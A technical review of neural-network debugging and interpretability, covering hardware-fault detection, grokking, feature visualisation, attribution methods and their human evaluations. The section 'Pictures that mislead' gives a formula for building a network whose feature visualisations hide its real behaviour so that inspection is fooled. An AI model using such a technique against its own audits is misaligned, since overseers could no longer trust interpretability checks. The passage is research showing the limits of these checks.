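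$$(AB)\mathbf{1} = A(B\mathbf{1})$$

The right-hand side takes much less computation than the full product, so it can be used to check the product. Rounding also causes small mismatches, so AEGIS repeats suspicious calculations while the GPU is idle and compares the results bit by bit.

Over 35 million GPU-hours, AEGIS found 18 incidents and 13 faulty GPUs, and it slowed training by 0.86%. At that rate, a run on 10,000 GPUs would have an incident about every eight days. Checks for NaN or infinite values missed most of the incidents. Repeating a test isn't reliable either, since one faulty GPU gave a different loss in only one of 50 identical small training runs.

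### What developers use

Amazon and ByteDance are probably not typical. For *An Investigation into Maintenance Support for Neural Networks*, Zohra and Johnson (2025) interviewed four academic researchers, who mentioned print statements, their own scripts and the charting services Comet ML and Weights & Biases. One preferred to have ChatGPT write debugging code and wanted a tool that would recommend a fix when the test loss kept rising. Another doubted that automation could handle the deeper problems. Four interviews can't show how common any of this is, but Jiang and Huang (2026) also say in *Beyond Loss and Accuracy* that developers still rely on coarse, noisy signals. Jiang and Huang are promoting TrainCheck, so they have an interest in making that claim.

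*A Systematic Survey on Debugging Techniques for Machine Learning Systems* (Nguyen, Tian et al., 2025) compared published techniques with an existing catalogue of real faults. Research had explicitly addressed 48% of the debugging challenges identified in the survey, but had not addressed 52.6% of the issues reported on GitHub or 70.3% of the problems developers described in interviews. These figures measure what researchers have studied, not which tools developers use. The survey's search left out OSDI, the conference where TrainCheck appeared, so it may understate recent progress. Common unsolved difficulties included preparing specialised data and understanding the training process.

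### Following what a model learns

Even when a training run is healthy, it can be unclear what the network is learning and when. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. It soon memorised the 30% of pairs in its training data but kept failing on the others. Thousands of epochs later, its test loss fell sharply, a delayed improvement known as grokking.

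They took the finished network apart and found that it represents numbers as waves. For inputs $a$ and $b$, it scores each possible answer $c$ with a sum of terms of the form

$$\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k}{113}(a + b - c)\right)$$

for a few values of $k$. Each term reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the right remainder, so the correct answer gets the highest total.

Nanda and colleagues then calculated the loss at checkpoints, the copies of the weights saved during training, first with only the important waves left in and then with those waves removed. Both measures showed that the wave-based method developed gradually, well before the test loss fell. The sudden improvement came at the end, as the network shed what it had memorised.

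These measures require already knowing the algorithm, and nobody knows a large language model's algorithms in such detail. Even for the same task, a new run may produce different values of $k$. Barez and colleagues treat the study of how models learn as a separate research direction, called developmental interpretability. Persona vectors, which represent character traits in a language model, offer a less complete but more practical way to follow changes during training.

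Checkpoint analysis can be either real-time or a-posteriori, because a researcher can run the same calculation on a checkpoint while training continues, in time to stop the run, or years after it has ended. A fault that appears and disappears between two saves may leave no trace in the checkpoints. Saving can also fail. In five of the silent problems Plumbline found, a resumed run didn't continue from the state the checkpoint was supposed to preserve.

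## Feature visualisation in an image classifier

An image classifier can have thousands of units, and nobody specifies what each one should respond to. Feature visualisation is one way to find out what they learned to respond to. A program generates an image that activates a chosen unit as strongly as possible, and a person guesses from the image what the unit detects.

The best-known studies are of InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, a classifier with 6.8 million weights trained on ImageNet photographs. A "unit" in these studies is usually a channel, the whole map that one filter produces. InceptionV1 has roughly 7,000 channels.

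### From photographs to noise

Zeiler and Fergus ran a real photograph through the network, kept one activation in a layer, set the others in that layer to zero and sent the remaining one back to the pixels. On the way back, the filters ran in reverse, and each pooling step returned the value to the position where it had found the maximum. The resulting picture showed which pattern in the photograph had caused the activation. According to Barez and colleagues' summary, early layers detected edges and deeper layers responded to increasingly complex patterns.

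Activation maximisation needs no photograph. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, trace the idea to 2009 and explain how to make it work well. The program starts from random noise, uses the gradient to move every pixel a little in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats. Unlike in training, the weights stay fixed and the image changes. With a penalty for unnatural images, the goal is

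$$x^* = \arg\max_x \,\big[a(x) - \lambda R(x)\big]$$

and each step is

$$x \leftarrow x + \eta \, \frac{\partial}{\partial x}\big[a(x) - \lambda R(x)\big]$$

where $x$ is the image, $a(x)$ is the activation, $R(x)$ is the penalty, $\lambda$ sets its strength and $\eta$ is the step size, as in training. The same procedure works for a single neuron, a channel or a class. For a class, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert prefer to maximise the score that goes into the softmax, because the easiest way to raise the probability that comes out is often to suppress the other classes.

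### Why the penalty matters

Without a penalty or some other constraint, the program produces an image full of noise that the unit responds to very strongly. A small change $\delta$ to the image alters the activation by approximately

$$a(x + \delta) - a(x) \approx \sum_i g_i \, \delta_i$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient for the $i$-th pixel value. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 such values. If a barely visible change to one of them raises the activation by 0.001, then similar changes to all of them raise it by about 150. The program therefore has no need to draw an object, since a faint pattern across the whole image will do. Adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to fool a classifier, exploit the same weakness.

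The network's architecture helps explain why the pattern is so fine. Suppose a filter three pixels wide moves two pixels at a time. Every other pixel then falls under two positions of the filter and the pixels in between fall under one, so the gradient tends to alternate between strong and weak. Pooling has a similar effect. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert think these effects are an important part of the explanation but don't claim to understand the noise fully.

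One simple penalty adds up the squared differences between neighbouring pixels. In a checkerboard that alternates between $-\varepsilon$ and $+\varepsilon$, each difference is $2\varepsilon$. If smooth shading covers the same range over 100 pixels, each difference is $2\varepsilon/100$, so the penalty per pair is 10,000 times smaller. However, the penalty also discourages genuine edges.

Another remedy is to shift, rotate and rescale the image at random before each step. A pattern that depends on exact pixel positions no longer produces a strong activation after a small shift, but a drawing of a curve still does. The third option is to restrict the search with a separate model of what photographs look like. This gives the most realistic results, but it can be unclear which parts came from the classifier and which from the other model.

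For most of their images, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert used random transformations, with shifts of up to 16 pixels and rotations of up to 5 degrees. They also had the program adjust waves of different frequencies instead of individual pixels, which reduced the fine noise. Each image took 2,560 steps.

### Synthetic images and dataset examples

A simpler way to study a unit is to collect the photographs that activate it most, as Zeiler and Fergus did with image patches. These dataset examples show what the unit responds to in practice, and researchers can also look at photographs that activate it only moderately. The examples can be ambiguous because things in photographs occur together. If the top examples all show dogs' faces, the unit may respond to the face, the eyes or the fur.

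A synthetic image can separate these possibilities because the program adds only what raises the activation, subject to the penalty, but it can also mislead. For one unit in a middle layer of InceptionV1, the synthetic image looked like the top of a dog's head, with eyes. The researchers then generated several images at once, with a reward for differences between them. Some had no eyes, which suggested that the unit responded mostly to fur. The dataset examples, which included a spoon with a similar colour and texture, supported this.

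Some units respond to more than one kind of feature, such as one that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. This problem later led researchers to sparse autoencoders.

### One curve detector

*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) examined one unit in unusual depth: 3b:379, named after its layer and number. The unit's synthetic images always showed a curve at a particular angle, even when the program rewarded variety. Many of its top dataset examples were clocks, so it might have been a clock detector.

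Cammarata sorted more than 800 image patches by hand without seeing their activations, which covered the whole range from strong inhibition to strong excitation. When the unit was highly active, the patch nearly always contained a curve at the orientation the unit detects. Flatter curves and curves tilted away from that orientation produced weaker activations, and curves tilted more than 45 degrees away tended to inhibit the unit.

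However, the unit is active in only 11% of cases, and usually weakly. When the researchers weighted each case by the size of the activation, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the unit's total output. They attributed the rest to labelling errors and noise, since a closer analysis of some patches labelled "unrelated" showed faint curves that Cammarata had missed. That analysis isn't fully independent evidence, because it used feature visualisation to draw what had activated the unit.

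In a cleaner test, simple computer-drawn curves raised the activation of 3b:379 to as much as 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs, which rules out the clock theory. Changes of colour and brightness made little difference. When the researchers rotated photographs, the unit's activation faded and the next curve detector in the layer responded instead, so that together the units covered every angle. One weakness was that barely perceptible changes to a drawn curve could move the activation by several standard deviations.

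The remaining checks concern the weights. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) found that a curve detector takes much of its input from simpler curve detectors in earlier layers. Its positive weights lie along the shape of the curve, so it adds up short pieces of curve in the right places. Pieces at opposing angles have negative weights. *Zoom In* also describes setting all the weights by hand to match this account, and *Curve Circuits* (2021) compares the result with the original. The hand-made units respond much like InceptionV1's own across a range of angles and radii. This is the strongest evidence, since a wrong account of the mechanism would be unlikely to reproduce the behaviour.

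More complex units are harder to check. One unit in a later layer responds to dogs' heads facing left or right, and the image synthesised to activate it is recognisable but anatomically impossible. From the weights, Olah and colleagues concluded that the network first detects left-facing and right-facing heads in separate pathways, which inhibit each other, and then combines them. They had not yet tested this by editing the weights.

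### Tests on people

Most users will look at some pictures and guess what a unit responds to rather than spend weeks studying it. Several experiments have measured how accurate such guesses are.

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed ten people nine images that strongly activated a unit in InceptionV1 and nine that activated it weakly. The participants then chose which of two new photographs activated the unit more. They were right 82% of the time when the example images were synthetic and 92% when they were photographs, compared with about 50% when they saw no examples. In a second experiment with 23 people, the figures were 72% and 91%. Experts did no better than lay people, and units the researchers had picked for their clarity were not significantly easier than random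 ones.

Photographs arguably have an unfair advantage when the test also uses photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that the purpose is to explain how the network handles natural images. That's reasonable, but a participant could still match one clock with another without realising that the unit responds to the curve.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, designed a task that depends more on understanding what causes a unit to activate. They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, placing a square patch where it reduced the activation most in one copy and least in the other. The participants, 323 crowdworkers and two of the researchers, had to pick the copy that activated the unit more.

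If synthetic images isolate the cause, they should help most in this task. Crowdworkers scored 67% with synthetic images, 66% to 67% with photographs and other alternatives, and 60% with no reference images. Picking the copy in which the main object was more visible would have scored about 63%. The two researchers did only slightly better than the crowdworkers. A square of fixed size can't always cover exactly the part that matters. This may have lowered all the scores, but it doesn't explain why synthetic images had no advantage.

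*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) again used the task of choosing between two photographs, this time with 767 units from nine classifiers and more than 1,900 crowdworkers. People scored around 80% when photographs illustrated what a unit responds to, and less when synthetic images did. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than InceptionV1, even though some were much larger or had been trained on hundreds of times as many images.

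The scores also depended on testing people with the photographs that produced the highest and lowest activations. When the researchers used slightly less extreme photographs for two of the networks, accuracy with synthetic images fell almost to chance, and accuracy with photographs also dropped sharply. People had learned something about what activates a unit most strongly but little about how it usually behaves. The curve study revealed more about how units behave, partly because it sampled the full range of activations.

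### Pictures that mislead

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks whose synthetic images had nothing to do with their normal behaviour. In one example, a unit responds to feathers in photographs but its synthetic image shows a doughnut. The trick is a small added classifier whose output $E$ is 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthetic image. If $F$ is the activation of a feather unit, $D$ that of a doughnut unit and $k$ a large number, the deceptive unit computes

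$$A = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(F - k(1 - E)\big) + \mathrm{ReLU}\big(D - kE\big)$$

For a photograph, the second term is zero and $A = F$. For a synthetic image, the first term is zero and $A = D$. The added classifier can easily distinguish the two because activation maximisation starts from noise and its images look unlike photographs at every step. Applying this method to every unit in InceptionV1's last layer reduced the network's accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%. A second method gave all 512 units in one layer of another network nearly identical visualisations, with no loss of accuracy.

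This proves that a synthetic image can't be used to certify a model someone else supplied. Adding dataset examples doesn't fully solve the problem, since *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits* (2024) presents an attack that changes both kinds of picture at once. Earlier, *Adversarial Attacks on Feature Visualization Methods* (Eickenberg, Belilovsky and Marty) proposed a general way to modify a model so that its synthetic images change.

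Ordinary training, unlike deliberate manipulation, gives a network no obvious reason to process synthetic images differently from photographs. Geirhos and colleagues accept that such manipulation may rarely be plausible, so they also tested an unmodified InceptionV1. They made a synthetic image for each class and compared the activations it produced in every layer with those produced by real photographs. On their scale, 1 means as similar as two photographs of the same class and 0 means as similar as photographs of different classes. The score was close to 0 for the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third.

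So even in a normal network, a synthetic image can produce the right output through unusual intermediate activations. But the test covered only units in the last layer. It is weaker evidence about early units such as curve detectors, which have fewer layers before them where activations could become unusual.

Geirhos and colleagues also proved that the images with the highest and lowest activations are generally not enough to predict a unit's response to other images. The problem arises even for a very simple unit with two pixels, each between 0 and 1. Compare

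$$f_1 = 0.9x_1 + 0.1x_2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad f_2 = 0.1x_1 + 0.9x_2$$

Both $f_1$ and $f_2$ have their maximum of 1 when both pixels are white and their minimum of 0 when both are black, so their visualisations are identical. But when only the first pixel is white, $f_1$ is 0.9 and $f_2$ is 0.1. The theorem rules out guaranteed prediction, but prediction can still succeed in particular cases, and people in the experiments did better than chance. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualisation to come up with ideas about a unit but not to confirm them.

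### Use in debugging

Debugging suits that advice, because a developer can test an idea by changing the network. Ju, Park and Lee (2023), in *NeuroInspect*, start with images that a classifier gets wrong. For each image they look for the smallest change $\omega$ to the activations just before the final decision that would produce the right answer, by minimising

$$L\big(h(z + \omega), y\big) + \lambda_1 \lVert\omega\rVert_1 + \lambda_2 \lVert\omega\rVert_2$$

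where $z$ is the list of activations, $h$ is the final layer, $y$ is the correct class and $L$ is the usual classification loss. The other two terms keep the change small and confined to a few neurons. A positive entry in $\omega$ means that a neuron was not active enough, and a negative one means it was too active. The neurons that rank highest across many mistakes are the suspects.

The tool then generates an image of what each suspect neuron responds to within a given class. It maximises the neuron's activation and the class score together, while CLIP, a separate model trained on 400 million pairs of images and text, keeps the image close to a description of the class. If many training photographs of fireboats include jets of water, the classifier may predict "fireboat" from the water even when no boat is present. A developer who recognises the jet in the generated image can weaken the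 link between that neuron and the class without retraining the network.

Ju and colleagues report better predictions for the classes that networks had performed worst on. The pictures are easier to read than ordinary synthetic images, but some of what they show may come from CLIP rather than the classifier. The edit to the final layer therefore tests the diagnosis better than the picture does. Researchers have also used synthetic images to search for trojans, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker can trigger with a chosen pattern.

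By 2026, much of the field's attention had moved to language models. Barez and colleagues credit the InceptionV1 studies with laying the foundation for this work, but activation maximisation doesn't transfer easily to text. The method follows a gradient to adjust an image in small steps, such as making a pixel slightly brighter, and there are no such steps between one word and another. To learn what a feature in a language model represents, researchers usually begin with the passages of text that activate it most, which are the equivalent of dataset examples.

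## Input attribution tested on classifiers with known bugs

Input attribution divides responsibility for a single prediction among the input features, such as the pixels of a photograph or the readings of a sensor. For images, the result is usually a heat map, also known as a saliency map. Feature visualisation instead shows what a unit responds to in general.

It is hard to know whether an attribution map is right. If a classifier labels a photograph "boat" and the map highlights the water, either the classifier relies on water or the attribution method is wrong. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) wrote in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* that they could not think of an experiment that would distinguish these two errors. Researchers can avoid this problem by deliberately training a classifier to rely on water, because they then know what the map should show.

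### Ways to score an input

The simplest method uses the gradient. If $S$ is the classifier's score for a class and $x_i$ is the value of pixel $i$, the map is

$$M_i = \left| \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i} \right|$$

These maps tend to be speckled, so a variant called SmoothGrad averages the gradients over many copies of the image with random noise added.

Gradients can assign zero attribution to an input that affects the output. The function $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$ rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ its gradient is 0, so the input receives zero attribution, even though the output is higher than it was at $x = 0$.

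Sundararajan, Taly and Yan designed integrated gradients to solve this problem. The method picks a baseline input $x'$, usually a black image, and adds up the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the real input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha (x - x'))}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha$$

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the points on the line are $2\alpha$. The gradient is 1 until $\alpha = \tfrac12$ and 0 after that, so the integral is $\tfrac12$. The attribution is therefore $(2 - 0) \times \tfrac12 = 1$, which equals the whole rise in the output. In general, the attributions add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness.

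The attributions depend on the choice of baseline. With a black baseline, a black pixel gets an attribution of zero however much the classifier relies on it. Sundararajan and colleagues also argued that integrated gradients is the only method with certain desirable properties. Other researchers found counterexamples, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) gives other sets of properties that only integrated gradients satisfies.

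SHAP uses an idea from game theory, the Shapley value. Suppose the inputs switch from their baseline values to their real values one at a time. The Shapley value of an input is the change in output when it switches, averaged over every possible order. For a set $N$ of $M$ inputs,

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|! \, (M - |S| - 1)!}{M!} \, \big[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \big]$$

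where $v(S)$ is the output when only the inputs in $S$ have their real values.

Take an AND function, whose output is 1 only if both inputs are 1, and a baseline of 0 for each. If the first input switches first, it adds 0 and the second adds 1. In the other order, the second adds 0 and the first adds 1. The average is

$$\phi_1 = \phi_2 = \tfrac12 \cdot 0 + \tfrac12 \cdot 1 = \tfrac12$$

Removing one input at a time would give each of the two inputs a score of 1, for a total of 2, although the output rose by only 1.

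SHAP and integrated gradients are both complete, but they can give different attributions. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with inputs 1 and 3 and a baseline of 0, integrated gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, because the smaller input determines the output all along the line from the baseline to the input. The Shapley value gives each input half the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between them somewhat subjective.

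Computing an exact Shapley value requires the classifier's output for all $2^M$ subsets of the $M$ input features, so SHAP estimates the value from a sample of subsets. Some of these subsets produce mixtures of real and baseline values unlike anything in the training data, and the classifier's output for them may be odd.

LIME fits a simple model to the classifier's behaviour near one input. For a photograph, it divides the image into segments, blanks out random sets of them and records the classifier's output each time. Then it fits a linear model

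$$g(z) = b + \sum_j w_j z_j$$

where $z_j$ is 1 if segment $j$ is present and 0 if it is blank. The weight $w_j$ is the segment's score. In a well-known demonstration, LIME showed that a classifier recognised wolves by the snow behind them.

Grad-CAM works on the feature maps $A^k$ in the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. It averages the gradient of the class score over the $Z$ positions in each map, uses the result as that map's weight, and keeps the positive part of the weighted sum:

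$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial S}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad M = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big( \sum_k \alpha_k A^k \Big)$$

The last layer's maps are small, so the picture is coarse. To add detail, some researchers multiply the picture by a map from guided backpropagation, a relative of Zeiler and Fergus's method for projecting an activation back to the pixels. Guided backpropagation calculates gradients as usual, except that it sets negative gradients to zero at every ReLU.

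### Four kinds of bug

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) tested 15 attribution methods on networks with bugs in the training data, the weights or the test inputs. Most of the networks were small classifiers that distinguished birds from dogs.

For the first bug, the researchers pasted every bird in the training data onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The network learned to rely on the background, and classified empty photographs of sky and bamboo with 97% accuracy. Most of the attribution maps showed this reliance. The researchers measured each map's visual similarity to an ideal map that attributed the prediction entirely to the background. Identical images score 1 on this measure, and unrelated images score close to 0. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, while the other two, both variants of SmoothGrad, scored below 0.1.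 All 15 scored at least 0.78 in a second comparison, but it was lenient because the reference included the method's own map of the empty background.

Next, the researchers flipped 10% of the training labels. They compared two maps of the same image, one from a network trained on it with the right label and one from a network trained on it with the wrong label. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99, so nobody could pick out the mislabelled images by looking at the maps. This isn't very surprising, because a map shows where the evidence for an answer lies, and a dog is in the same part of the photograph whether its label is "dog" or "bird".

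The third bug was the wrong kind of input. The researchers gave pictures of clothing to networks trained on handwritten digits, on birds and dogs, or on ImageNet photographs, and compared the maps with those from a network trained on clothing. The gradient maps looked alike, with a similarity of 0.57 to 0.70, but their rankings of pixels by importance had practically zero correlation.

For the last bug, they replaced the weights of a network trained on ImageNet with random numbers, one layer at a time, starting from the output. The maps from guided backpropagation and several related methods hardly changed as this erased the upper layers' learned weights.

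### Maps that ignore the weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) had already used this bug to test attribution methods in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They reasoned that a map can't explain what a network has learned if it stays the same when the weights become random. In their experiments, gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, while maps from guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM did not. The unchanged maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness and involves no trained network.

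With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized, but the signs of the attributions were scrambled almost immediately. A linear model $f(x) = w \cdot x$ shows how this can happen. Its gradient is $w$, so random weights produce a map of pure noise. With a black baseline, integrated gradients produces $w_i x_i$ for each pixel, which is noise multiplied by the image, so the image remains visible.

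In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels. The networks memorised more than 95% of them but did no better than chance on new images. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, and a user could easily have taken the map for a sensible explanation.

*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every method it tested that leaves the gradient calculation unmodified reacted to random weights, which supports the original result of the weight test. But *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the outcome depends on the images. When a picture has only one object, a map that merely follows its outline looks right for almost any network. The paper instead used pictures with multiple objects and trained different networks to classify by different objects. Ordinary and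 guided backpropagation both highlighted the object that determined the label, and both passed this modified test.

So failing the test may partly reflect the choice of pictures. Passing it proves even less, since a method that drew fresh random noise for every network would pass. Researchers still use the test, which shows only that the maps depend on the weights, and sometimes read too much into it. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) found that randomising an image classifier's weights greatly changed its maps, and concluded that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees".

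### What people did with the maps

A map that reflects a bug is useful only if the person reading it notices the problem. In the 2020 study, Adebayo and colleagues asked 54 people, most of whom had some experience of machine learning, to act as quality testers for a company selling a dog-breed classifier. The testers saw photographs, predictions and maps, and rated the classifier's readiness for sale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). In the version with the background bug, each breed had its own background, such as snow for the Great Pyrenees and a canyon for beagles. The table gives some of the median ratings.

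| Classifier | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bug | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Breed-specific backgrounds | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Random training labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

People also rejected a classifier with a random top layer and one that had to label breeds it hadn't been trained on. But for these two bugs and the random labels, they relied mostly on the classifiers' wrong predictions rather than the attribution maps.

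The background bug is the best test of the maps because the test photographs had the same backgrounds as the training data, so people could learn little about the bug from the predictions. Gradient and SmoothGrad maps made people more doubtful of the classifier, though some still recommended it. Integrated gradients didn't help; with those maps, people gave the faulty classifier a mean rating of 3.05 and the healthy one 2.81. Everyone in the study saw maps, so it can't show how people would have rated the classifiers without them. Most people also know what a beagle looks like, and they might rely more on maps for less familiar subjects.

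In that study, every picture contained the misleading background. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) examines the harder case in which the user doesn't know what the misleading cue is and may have no images that contain it. The experiments used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, with a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background planted in the training images of one class. A classifier counted as faulty only if adding the cue to other images switched its answer to that class more than 85% of the time, and as healthy only if this happened no more than 10% of the time.

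The results for gradient maps of hand X-rays are typical of the tag:

- On images with the tag, the faulty classifier's maps had a similarity of 0.65 to an ideal map that highlighted only the tag. Someone who already suspected the tag could have confirmed it.
- On images without the tag, the maps of the faulty and healthy classifiers had a similarity of 0.37. They did differ, but two healthy classifiers might differ too, and a map can't highlight a tag that isn't in the picture.
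- On images with the tag, the healthy classifier's maps had a similarity of 0.56 to the same ideal map, although that classifier ignored the tag. A user could easily have raised a false alarm.

Guided backpropagation was best at showing a known tag, scoring 0.81, but it was also the most prone to false alarms. No method reliably revealed the blur, even when the researchers knew about it. This is a basic weakness of heat maps, which can highlight a blurred background without showing that the blur is what matters.

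The 2022 study also included 200 participants and a control group that saw only predictions. The researchers warned some of the participants about possible misleading cues. These are the median ratings for the faulty classifier:

| Explanation | Without warning | With warning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |

The explanations made people less confident, but a rating of 3 is neutral and wouldn't stop a launch. People rejected the classifier only when they had both been warned and seen results from TCAV, a method that tests for a concept named in advance.

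*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion. It proposes a different measure that allows comparison across all types of explanation, and argues that some types may be effective even for unknown cues. The choice of method also matters when the cue is known. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) repeated the experiment with planted backgrounds and found that a smoothed and squared version of integrated gradients revealed the shortcut better than the original did.

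### An impossibility theorem

Better maps may not solve the problem, because some questions have no answer in an attribution. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, consider a user who wants to know how the output would respond if one input feature changed. A loan applicant, for instance, may want to know whether a higher credit score would help. Their theorem makes three main assumptions:

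- The attribution method is complete and linear. Linear here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature gets the attribution its own function would get alone. SHAP and integrated gradients meet both conditions.
- The baseline includes values outside the range of changes that the user cares about.
- The possible models include functions made of straight pieces joined together. Reasonably large ReLU networks can represent such functions.

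Suppose the user has any rule for deciding between two kinds of behaviour, such as "rising" and "falling", from the attribution alone. Let the sensitivity be the rule's success rate on models of one kind and the specificity its success rate on the other, each for the least favourable model. The theorem states that

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Tossing a coin achieves 0.5 on both, so the rule guarantees nothing better than guessing.

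An example with one feature shows why. Compare

$$f_1(x) = x \qquad \text{and} \qquad f_2(x) = \min(3x, \, 2 - x)$$

at $x = 1$ with a baseline of 0. Both functions rise from 0 to 1 overall, so any complete method must give the feature an attribution of 1 in both cases. But at $x = 1$ the first function is rising and the second is falling. The attribution is the same for an applicant who should raise the feature and one who should lower it. The gradient, which is $1$ for $f_1$ and $-1$ for $f_2$, tells them apart.

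The theorem concerns the worst case, and the methods might do better on networks trained on real data, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data such as credit records, but no method clearly beat guessing on images.

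These results are consistent with the finding that maps can reveal a planted background. The image experiments concerned the effect of changing a single pixel, whereas the maps of birds and dogs only had to separate the animal from the scenery. But the theorem extends to groups of features, so success with one planted background doesn't guarantee success with another.

Several cases escape the theorem. All the common methods work for linear models, and gradients work for sufficiently small changes. The user can also skip attribution and simply try out changed inputs. Suppose the output can't change faster than $L$ times the change in a feature, and the user wants to detect an effect of size $\varepsilon$ within a distance $\delta$. After $n$ random trials, the chance of detecting it is at least

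$$1 - \left( 1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta} \right)^n$$

For $L = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, five trials give a chance of 92%. But the number of trials needed grows exponentially with the number of features. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that a watermark of ten pixels needs about 20,000 trials for a chance of over 90%.

Correlated features also cause problems for attribution. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that ordinary attribution fails even for very simple functions of one group of correlated features, and proposes scoring whole groups instead. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when some of them are collinear, meaning that they carry nearly the same information. Two equally accurate models may rely on different features from a collinear pair, so a ranking that is faithful to each model must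 change between them.

### Attribution to training examples and components

Mislabelled images left little trace in the heat maps, but researchers can look for them directly by attributing a prediction to training examples. The obvious way is to remove one example, retrain the network and see what changes, which is far too expensive to repeat for every example. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. If $g_z$ is the gradient of the loss on a training example with respect to the weights, $g_{\text{test}}$ is the same for a test example, and $n$ is the number of training examples, then removing the training example changes the test loss by roughly

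$$\frac{1}{n} \, g_{\text{test}}^{\top} H^{-1} g_z$$

The matrix $H$ contains the second derivatives of the average training loss and describes how the other examples constrain the weights. A positive result means the example helped. The formula assumes a convex loss, which deep networks don't have, and $H$ is enormous for a large model, but approximations have made the method usable on language models with up to 52 billion weights. Another method, TracIn, avoids $H$ by summing the products of training and test gradients over the training run.

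In the 2020 study, Adebayo and colleagues briefly tried influence functions on the same bugs. They ranked training images by each image's influence on its own loss, and had to check 11% of the training set on average to find a mislabelled image. A random order would require checking about half. For test images with a planted background, 91% of the most influential training images were also "spurious". That figure is hard to judge because every training image in the main experiment had one of the planted backgrounds. The researchers called for much more testing. Seeing influential images did not lead participants in the 2022 study to reject the faulty classifier.

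A third kind of attribution divides responsibility among a network's own components, such as neurons or layers. One common method, activation patching, runs the network on a normal input, then on a corrupted one, then on the corrupted one again with one component's activation copied from the normal run. The component's score is how much of the original output this recovers. Attribution patching estimates the same score by multiplying the change in activation by a gradient, much as the OpenAI researchers did to pick out sparse-autoencoder features. Attribution graphs extend the idea to the links between internal features.

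In *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) argue that all three kinds of attribution use the same few techniques and that researchers should study them together. The table gives examples from their classification.

| Technique | Input features | Training examples | Components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change something and observe | Occlusion, SHAP | Removing an example and retraining | Activation patching |
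| Follow gradients | Gradient saliency, Grad-CAM, integrated gradients | Influence functions, TracIn | Attribution patching |
| Fit a linear model | LIME | Datamodels, TRAK | COAR |

Datamodels predict a model's output from the set of examples it was trained on, and TRAK is a version that needs less compute. COAR predicts the effect of removing several components by adding up their separate scores.

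The scheme helps reveal gaps. For instance, second derivatives are common in methods for attribution to training examples, but Zhang and colleagues list no method that uses them for components. The kinds of attribution can also complement each other. Attribution to inputs might show no use of a sensitive feature in a particular prediction, while attribution to components finds neurons that encode a bias.

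Zhang and colleagues discuss the objection that the three fields have different aims and have done well separately. They also accept that some methods, including sparse autoencoders, don't fit the table. A technique shared between fields can also require very different amounts of computation and mean different things. Blanking out a pixel takes one more run of the network, while removing a training example properly means retraining, which produces a different network. The scheme is most convincing as a warning about shared weaknesses, because a linear model that adds up separate effects will miss interactions, whether the effects are those of pixels, training examples or neurons.

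### Current use

Input attribution is no longer central to interpretability research. Barez and colleagues' survey covers saliency methods in a short part of a chapter on the wider field, but has a separate chapter on training-data attribution. Engineers still use input attribution where each input has a clear meaning.

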